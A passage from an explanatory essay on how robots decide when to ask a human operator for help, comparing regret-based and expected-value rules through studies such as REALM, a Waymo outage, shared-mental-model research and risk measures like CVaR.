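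The outdoor study found no significant difference in trust between its three conditions. But participants rated trust only once per session, so the ratings could easily have missed a change that fades by 8% a trial.

### Choosing what kind of help to ask for

The search operator can only look. Many robots could ask for less than a full takeover, and the request cost then depends on what they ask for. In *REALM*, Hagenow and Shah (2025) let a robot arm act alone, ask the person to choose between two paths, ask for corrections along one direction of movement, or hand over control.

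The arm first generates 50 versions of what it might do next. If they fall into two neat bundles, picking a bundle would remove most of the uncertainty, so the press of a button is enough. If they spread out in every direction, only a takeover will do. REALM estimates how much uncertainty each kind of help would leave, turns this into a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the score by a weight that is lower for more demanding help. The weights below are the ones from the user study, and the certainty scores are invented to show how the choice works:

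| Kind of help | Weight | Two clear paths: certainty after help | Weighted | No clear path: certainty after help | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Choose a path | 0.954 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Correct one direction | 0.885 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Take over | 0.862 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A takeover always scores 0.862, because REALM assumes that the person knows what to do and does it almost perfectly, so the robot never acts alone when its certainty is below that number. The number works like a threshold for asking, but Hagenow and Shah set it by adjusting the weights until the requests felt right, and it doesn't account for how bad an error would be. A robot that can't decide between two equally good paths will ask about them even if the choice doesn't matter.

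Ten people used REALM to help an arm pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it in the correct bin. The arm had no camera, so only the person could see where things were. Everyone finished the task both with REALM and with a simpler system that handed over full control whenever the arm was uncertain. REALM needed significantly less time and input, and seven of the ten preferred it, but perceived workload did not differ significantly. As in the outdoor study, the amount of help people gave was a poor measure of how hard the work felt.

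The expected-value rule extends easily to a choice among several kinds of help. For each kind, the designer adds the penalty for requesting it to the average loss from the errors that would remain, and the robot picks the lowest total. Regret is harder to extend, because comparing several options two at a time can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. The designer would have to pick one option as the reference for all the others, as Jiang and Wang did for places in the queue.

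### When every robot asks at once

All these studies had one robot per person. In a fleet, a single event can make many robots ask for help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the decision. Waymo said the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

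Requests wait longer when robots ask at the same time, even if the operator's average load stays the same. Suppose each of the ten search robots asks in one step out of five and the operator can answer three requests per step. On average two requests arrive per step, so the operator is busy two-thirds of the time. If the robots ask independently, a request waits about 0.15 steps on average. Now suppose a common cause makes all ten ask together in every fifth step. The operator answers three requests immediately, three after one step, three after two steps and the last after three. The average wait is then 1.2 steps, eight times as long.

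A shared cause of error also changes the value of an answer. Suppose ten robots share a possible fault, so that their readings are either all right or all wrong, with a 4% chance that they are wrong. Acting without help has an expected loss of 1.2 per robot, and asking from the first place in the queue has a loss of 1.5, so no robot asks under the expected-value rule. The team then loses 12 on average, although one request would have settled all ten readings for a loss of 1.5. With squared regret, three robots ask, for a total loss of 9, and the other seven act on their own readings unless the station passes the answer on. Both rules go wrong because they treat each reading as a separate question. A station that grouped similar requests and sent one answer to the whole group would help the team more than switching rules.

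A burst may also reduce the quality of the answers. Costen, Gautier and colleagues allow for this in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*. In their model, several robots share one person, and how well that person helps depends on things the robots can't observe directly, such as attention and skill.

### A study that would compare the two rules

Some research on regret-based robots has come close to such a test. The grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes plans to try regret-based decisions with people in the loop, on a team of different kinds of robots and on a humanoid manufacturing robot. Rahman, Liao and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to assembly work in *A regret-based autonomy allocation scheme for human-robot shared vision systems*. They later evaluated it in an assembly task, according to the abstract of their 2017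 chapter, which gives no result. *Mitigating Over-Assistance in Teleoperated Mobile Robots via Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* applies regret theory to a different problem, in which a robot interferes too much while a person is driving it.

A proper comparison could keep the simulated search field and put real people at the station. In a first session, each participant would take the camera-image test and answer the regret survey, reworded for searching and with the feedback they will get on the job. In later sessions, each would work with four teams of robots:

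| Team | How the robots decide to ask | What a comparison with the first team tests |
|---|---|---|
| Own regret | Regret rule with this participant's Q and w | |
| Borrowed regret | Regret rule with another participant's Q and w | whether it matters whose regret the robots copy |
| Standard expected value | Error cost set by the owner of the search | whether regret lowers the total cost |
| Matched expected value | Error cost adjusted until the team uses as many services as the first | whether regret picks better requests or just a different number |

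The matched team matters most because it keeps the number of requests equal. All four teams should use the participant's measured accuracy. The order of the teams should vary between participants, and the fields should be equally difficult.

A test needs to put a real price on the operator's time. As a second task, participants could check detections for a small payment each and lose money for every missed object and false alarm. The income a person gives up to answer a request would then directly measure the cost of that request. Paying well for the second task in some sessions and badly in others would reproduce the cheap and expensive conditions of the 2019 simulation without also changing the sensor. A few bursts of requests with a common cause would show how each team copes when the queue suddenly fills.

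The main result should be the total cost, calculated from the prices used to set participants' pay, with objects found, false alarms and waiting times reported separately. The experiment should also measure workload and trust separately, and directly test Jiang and Wang's claim that operators would find the regret team's decisions more acceptable. The experimenter could occasionally stop the search and ask participants whether the last request was worth the interruption. It would be just as important to show them some readings that the robots had acted on alone and ask whether they would have wanted to see them.

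Twenty participants would probably be too few. The learned policy in the outdoor study lowered workload by 4.3 points compared with the fixed threshold, and scores within each condition had a standard deviation of 12 to 14. A study would need about 75 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two teams if a participant's scores with the two teams had a correlation of 0.5, or about 30 if the correlation were 0.8. A pilot with a dozen people could narrow that range. It would also show how many of them have a regret function curved enough for the own-regret and matched teams to ask about different cells, since participants whose two teams ask about the same cells can't help distinguish the rules.

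## Whether a robot should copy human regret

An experiment with real operators could show what happens when robots copy a person's regret. It couldn't fully settle whether robots should do so, because the way people choose sometimes differs from what they want done on their behalf.

Jiang and Wang argue from three premises that robots should copy human regret. The operator supervises the robots, so robots that take over some of the managing should decide as the operator would. Teams do better when their members share a mental model, meaning a common understanding of the task and of how the team works. And regret is part of how people choose. Either the person or the robot has to adapt, and Jiang and Wang write in the warehouse paper that it is "neither feasible nor moral" to make people think mechanically.

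### Acting for a supervisor

People don't want an accountant to repeat the mistakes they would have made themselves, but they do expect an investment adviser to respect their dislike of large losses, even if the adviser doesn't share it. So the supervisor's authority is a reason for a robot to copy the supervisor's regret only if that regret reflects what the supervisor values, rather than a mistake.

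One way to find out whether a supervisor's regret reflects a priority or a habit is to show them the totals. In the earlier example of 1,000 cells, the expected-value robot cost 1,410 on average and the robot with squared regret cost 1,500. A supervisor who still wants the second robot after seeing both figures is expressing a priority, while one who switches to the first probably had a habit they wouldn't want copied.

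In 2015, Wang called the regret-based decisions "suboptimal" but accepted such a loss because better teamwork was supposed to make up for it. In this example, the improvement would have to be worth at least 90 per 1,000 cells, so the case for copying regret depends heavily on the evidence about shared mental models.

### What teammates shared in the experiments

The warehouse paper says that Mathieu and colleagues "proved" that a shared mental model improves a team's performance. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately filled in a grid of paired comparisons. The researchers used an algorithm to turn the grids into networks and measured how well the two teammates' networks agreed, with separate measures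 for their models of the task and of the team. Pairs with more similar models worked together better afterwards and performed better.

This was a correlation, since the study measured similarity and did not assign it. The similarity was also in how the students understood their task and their team. Two teammates could agree completely on both and still differ over whether to risk losing 30 to save 1.5.

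The way similarity helped is also a problem for the argument. Mathieu and colleagues found that team processes fully accounted for the link between similar models and effectiveness, so similar models helped because the pairs worked together better. The Clemson search task leaves little teamwork to improve, because the station orders the requests and the operator looks at the next picture and answers.

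Results from working teams are less clear. In *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models on safety*, Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005) compared the mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither of the two types of shared model they measured had a significant linear relationship with safety or efficiency, but the two in combination predicted both.

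Wang's argument also depends on similarity mattering more than accuracy. Lim and Klein (2006) noted that few studies had examined accuracy, and that some theorists expected shared models to help only if they were also accurate. Similarity and accuracy are also hard to separate. In *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness*, a 2010 study of 67 three-person teams on a simulated search-and-capture task, teams with higher average cognitive ability had models that were both more similar and more accurate. Researchers who compare teams can therefore attribute to similarity an effect of accuracy or cognitive ability. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) were still asking how researchers should measure shared mental models, and called measurement the "thorn in the side" of the field.

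Even if the findings did carry over to robots, they would favour mutual understanding between operator and robot, which doesn't require the same attitude to risk. At a fixed price, the expected-value robot's whole rule is to ask whenever it is less than 95% sure, and an operator can learn that in a minute. A robot that uses the operator's own Q and w might feel more familiar, but few people could say in advance what their Q implies at a confidence of 0.97. This would be easy to test by showing operators a series of readings and asking them to guess which ones each robot would send.

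### The dispute over rationality

Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that if people feel regret and rejoicing, it can't be irrational for them to take those feelings into account when they choose. A bad feeling is a consequence like any other, and a person may reasonably give something up to avoid it.

*An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) gave this position a formal basis. For choices between two options, Sugden's axioms resemble those from which Savage derived expected utility, but they leave out transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some of the other axioms are stronger than Savage's. By this standard, a person who follows regret theory is consistent even if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

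In *Regret Theory: A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives* (2015), Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker admire the theory as a description of behaviour but reject the defence of it as a standard for rational choice. They argue that regret harms the person who feels it and brings no gain, because the outcome of the option someone turned down doesn't change what they have.

Loomes and Sugden seem to have the stronger argument for people, at least in the short run, because advice to ignore regret is of little use to someone who can't stop feeling it. But their defence depends entirely on the feeling. At a cell with a prior of 0.1, checking an "absent" reading has a cost of 1.5, while trusting it has an average cost of 1.36. A person who checks gets some peace of mind for the extra 0.14. A robot gets nothing for it, so checking makes sense only if it spares somebody else regret.

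### Whose regret counts

People mainly regret outcomes for which they hold themselves responsible. The operator is the most obvious person to feel regret when a robot misses an object, but an operator who has handed the decision to the robot may be angry or sad without regretting any choice of their own. Delegation gives the robot a reason to copy the operator, but it also removes some of the regret that copying is supposed to prevent.

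The supervisor did choose the robot's rule, and regret about a rule works differently from regret about a single cell. Suppose a supervisor with squared regret is setting up a search of 1,000 cells, each with a prior of 0.1. The robots will check every "present" reading, and the supervisor must decide whether they should also check the 660 "absent" ones. Checking those costs 990. Trusting them costs 30 per missed object, or 900 on average. Checking costs less only if the sensor has missed more than 33 objects, which happens in about one search out of four.

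The supervisor therefore compares two totals, which could differ by similar amounts in either direction. Squaring the possible differences and keeping their signs gives an average of about −23,000 for checking, so this regretful supervisor prefers to trust the "absent" readings. A robot that applies the same person's Q to one cell at a time instead checks every cell, because the possible regrets in a single cell are very unequal, 28.5 against 1.5. Most of that inequality averages out over a whole search.

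A supervisor might still feel each miss separately, especially if the objects are people. That is a good reason to set a higher penalty for errors, but it isn't obviously a reason to exaggerate differences between outcomes, which would also make the robots ask for help less often whenever the operator was expensive.

Copying human regret is easier to defend for a robot that handles its owner's own affairs, because one person pays, learns the results and feels the regret. In search and rescue, by contrast, the rescue service pays, the operator does the looking, and the missing people have the most to lose.

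### Four routes and a cycle

A choice between asking and acting can't produce a preference cycle, but a robot that chooses among several plans can. Suppose it has four routes, and the wind is equally likely to blow from any of four directions. The table shows what each route costs:

| Route | North wind | East wind | South wind | West wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
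| C | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Every route costs 15 on average, so the expected-value rule ranks them equally. B costs 10 more than A in three of the winds and 30 less in the other. Any strictly convex Q gives one difference of 30 more weight than three differences of 10, so the regret rule ranks B above A. With squared differences, the sum is −100 − 100 − 100 + 900 = +600. The same calculation ranks C above B, D above C, and A above D, so the robot's preferences form a cycle.

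The usual worry about such preferences is the money pump. Suppose each switch costs 4. With that cost included, moving from A to B loses 14 in three winds and saves 26 in the fourth. The robot still prefers to move, because the square of the saving (676) exceeds the sum of the squares of the losses (588). After four switches it is back on route A and has added 16 to its total cost, more than the average cost of a route. This could happen without anyone trying to exploit the robot, if it reconsiders its plan every minute while it waits for the wind, compares the plan with one alternative each time, and uses some battery to turn round.

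Regret theorists can reply that the pump turns a choice among four routes into a series of choices between two. If all four are available, someone who takes B can regret not having taken C or D, as well as A. Sugden's axioms handle larger choices by letting the preference between two options depend on what else is on offer. That stops the pump in this example, because the four routes cost 0, 10, 20 and 30 in some order in every wind, and each route has each cost in exactly one wind. Any method that treats the alternatives evenly therefore gives all four routes the same score, and the robot has no reason to pay for a switch.

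Regret theory doesn't specify how to combine an option's comparisons with several alternatives. *Regret Theory Predicts Decoy Effects in Risky and Multi-attribute Choice* (Walls, Howes and Lewis, 2024) compares an option with each alternative, then uses the largest, smallest or mean adjustment for regret or rejoicing. The model reproduces the decoy effect, in which people choose A over B more often when a third option is added that is plainly worse than A. No single version of the model reproduced all the effects studied. Walls and colleagues see this as support for the theory, since individual people rarely show all of them either. The decoy effect would be undesirable in a robot, because adding a useless kind of help to its options could change which useful kind it asks for.

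Scoring every option against one reference, as Jiang and Wang did for the queue, also removes the cycle. But the ranking then depends on the reference, as the four routes show with squared differences:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 600 | 0 | −600 | B |
| B | −600 | 0 | 600 | 0 | C |
| C | 0 | −600 | 0 | 600 | D |
| D | 600 | 0 | −600 | 0 | A |

A designer can get any of the four answers by choosing the reference. A robot in the queue can always default to its own reading, but a robot choosing among four routes may have no default.

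A reference with the same cost in every wind, say 15, avoids this. All four routes then tie, because each has the same four costs. But the rule no longer involves regret, because the score depends only on how likely each cost is, which makes it ordinary expected utility with a curve that bends at 15.

### Predicting the person without copying them

A robot can use a model of human choice without choosing that way itself. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) built robots that forecast what a person will do under risk and use those forecasts to pursue the robots' own reward. The forecasts came from a version of prospect theory, but a regret model could also provide them.

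Robots often predict people's choices by assuming that people pick the option with the higher average reward, apart from random errors. With two options, such a model gives the one with the lower average reward at most a 50% chance of being chosen. Yet when people are offered either $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, they tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average.

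In one study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running the red light would bring a $500 ticket, and stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. More of them preferred to stop than to keep going, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and stopping was the worse choice on average. A driverless car waiting to turn left across their path needs to account for this preference. In a second study, a robot arm stacking cups alongside a person predicted that the person would pick the safer cup and planned its movements to stay out of the way. People finished the task more efficiently with this arm than with one that used the standard model, and they preferred working with it.

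Kwon and colleagues found that modelling risk matters most when the options have similar average rewards. Many of the search robot's decisions are like that, but the robot has no operator choice to predict, because the operator answers whatever the station sends. The finding is more relevant to the warehouse. Suppose a robot is 90% sure of a pick, a dropped item costs 30 and the worker's time costs 7. Expected value favours an attempt, but a worker with squared regret would rather do the pick themselves. If the worker is free to step in, a robot that expects this can keep its gripper clear of the shelf, but it doesn't have to call the worker over to every other shelf with the same odds.

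Doubts about what a fitted Q measures also matter less when it is used for prediction. Even if the curve actually reflects how a person treats probabilities, its forecasts may be just as good, and the robot's designer can check them against what people do. A robot should copy the curve, however, only if it represents something worth copying.

### Stating priorities as costs

A supervisor who wants a more cautious robot can keep the expected-value rule and raise the penalty for an error. The supervisor can often set that penalty by saying how many looks they would accept to find one more object. If they would accept 100 looks, and each look has a penalty of 1.5, they value the object at 150, and the asking threshold is 1 − 1.5/150, or 0.99. This method takes one question, while the regret survey takes eighty, and other people can dispute the answer. For example, a rescue service may think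 that 100 looks is far too few for a missing child.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that adjusting costs to make a robot more careful can turn into "cost function hacking", and that a carelessly shaped cost function can make the robot behave irrationally. The danger is greatest when a designer changes the numbers until the behaviour looks right and nobody can say what they represent. A cost with a clear meaning is safer, and an overlooked object and a false alarm can have different costs.

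Expected value with stated costs suits tasks like the search, where the robot makes many separate decisions, the owner pays the total, and no single error is ruinous. It is less suitable when one bad run could bankrupt the owner, because an average gives little information about how bad the worst runs are.

### Risk measures chosen by axioms

For those tasks Majumdar and Pavone start from the properties that a sensible assessment of risk should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes the owner of a robot pay a deposit large enough to cover what the robot might cost. The deposit, in money, is the measure of risk. They propose six axioms for it:

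| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much whatever happens needs at least as large a deposit |
| Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together never need more than their two separate deposits |
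| Comonotone additivity | If the two robots' costs rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum |
| Law invariance | The same costs with the same chances need the same deposit |

Some popular measures fail, including one that adds the variance of the costs to their average. Suppose one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely conditions, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same conditions. This measure gives 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that uses it picks the second controller, even though its cost is never lower than the first's.

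Law invariance requires the same deposit for routes that have the same costs with the same chances. This is true of all four routes, so the axiom rules out the cycle among them. A regret theorist would reject the axiom for people, who may care what another route would have cost in the same wind. It is much harder to reject for an agency that cares only whether the owner can pay.

Expected cost meets all six axioms, and so does the worst case, although a car that judged every trip by its worst case would never leave the garage. Between them lies conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. In the search task it leads to a familiar rule. If α is the share and the chance of an error is below α, all the errors fall within the worst share, so the CVaR of acting is (1 − p)L/α. Asking costs h for certain, which gives an asking threshold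 of

p < 1 − αh/L.

If α is 0.1, the error cost is 30 and the request cost is 1.5, the threshold is 0.995. An expected-value robot with an error cost of 300 would make the same choices.

CVaR never makes a robot bolder than expected value does, because the average penalty over the worst outcomes can't be lower than the average over all outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every risk measure meeting the six axioms is a mixture of CVaRs, so none of these measures can make a robot bolder either. The regret rule can. When the penalty is 27 for a request and 30 for an error, a robot using expected value asks for help if its confidence is below 0.10. The threshold falls to 0.012 under squared regret and rises to 0.55 under CVaR with the worst half of outcomes. A robot that follows the axioms can therefore copy the human habit of buying insurance, but not the habit of gambling when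 a loss is nearly certain.

These measures are hard to apply to long tasks. If a robot applies CVaR once, to the total loss over a task, it can reject a plan at the start that it would accept from every position it could reach after one step. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure at each step instead, working backwards from the last. They admit that the result is harder to interpret, and in the search task it is also much larger. Suppose the robots trust all 660 "absent" readings. The average loss is 900, and in the worst tenth of searches it averages about 1,200. Applying the measure to the worst tenth at every cell and adding up gives 9,000, because this amounts to assuming bad luck at every cell in the same search.

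So these measures suit a robot that faces a few large decisions, or one that a regulator has to approve. Banking regulators made a similar choice in 2014, when they replaced an older measure of market risk with CVaR. The axioms don't determine how cautious the robot should be. Majumdar and Pavone suggest finding the measure that best explains how people judge risk in the task and giving it to the robot. This also copies people, but a robot limited to measures that meet the axioms would learn a person's caution without learning circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
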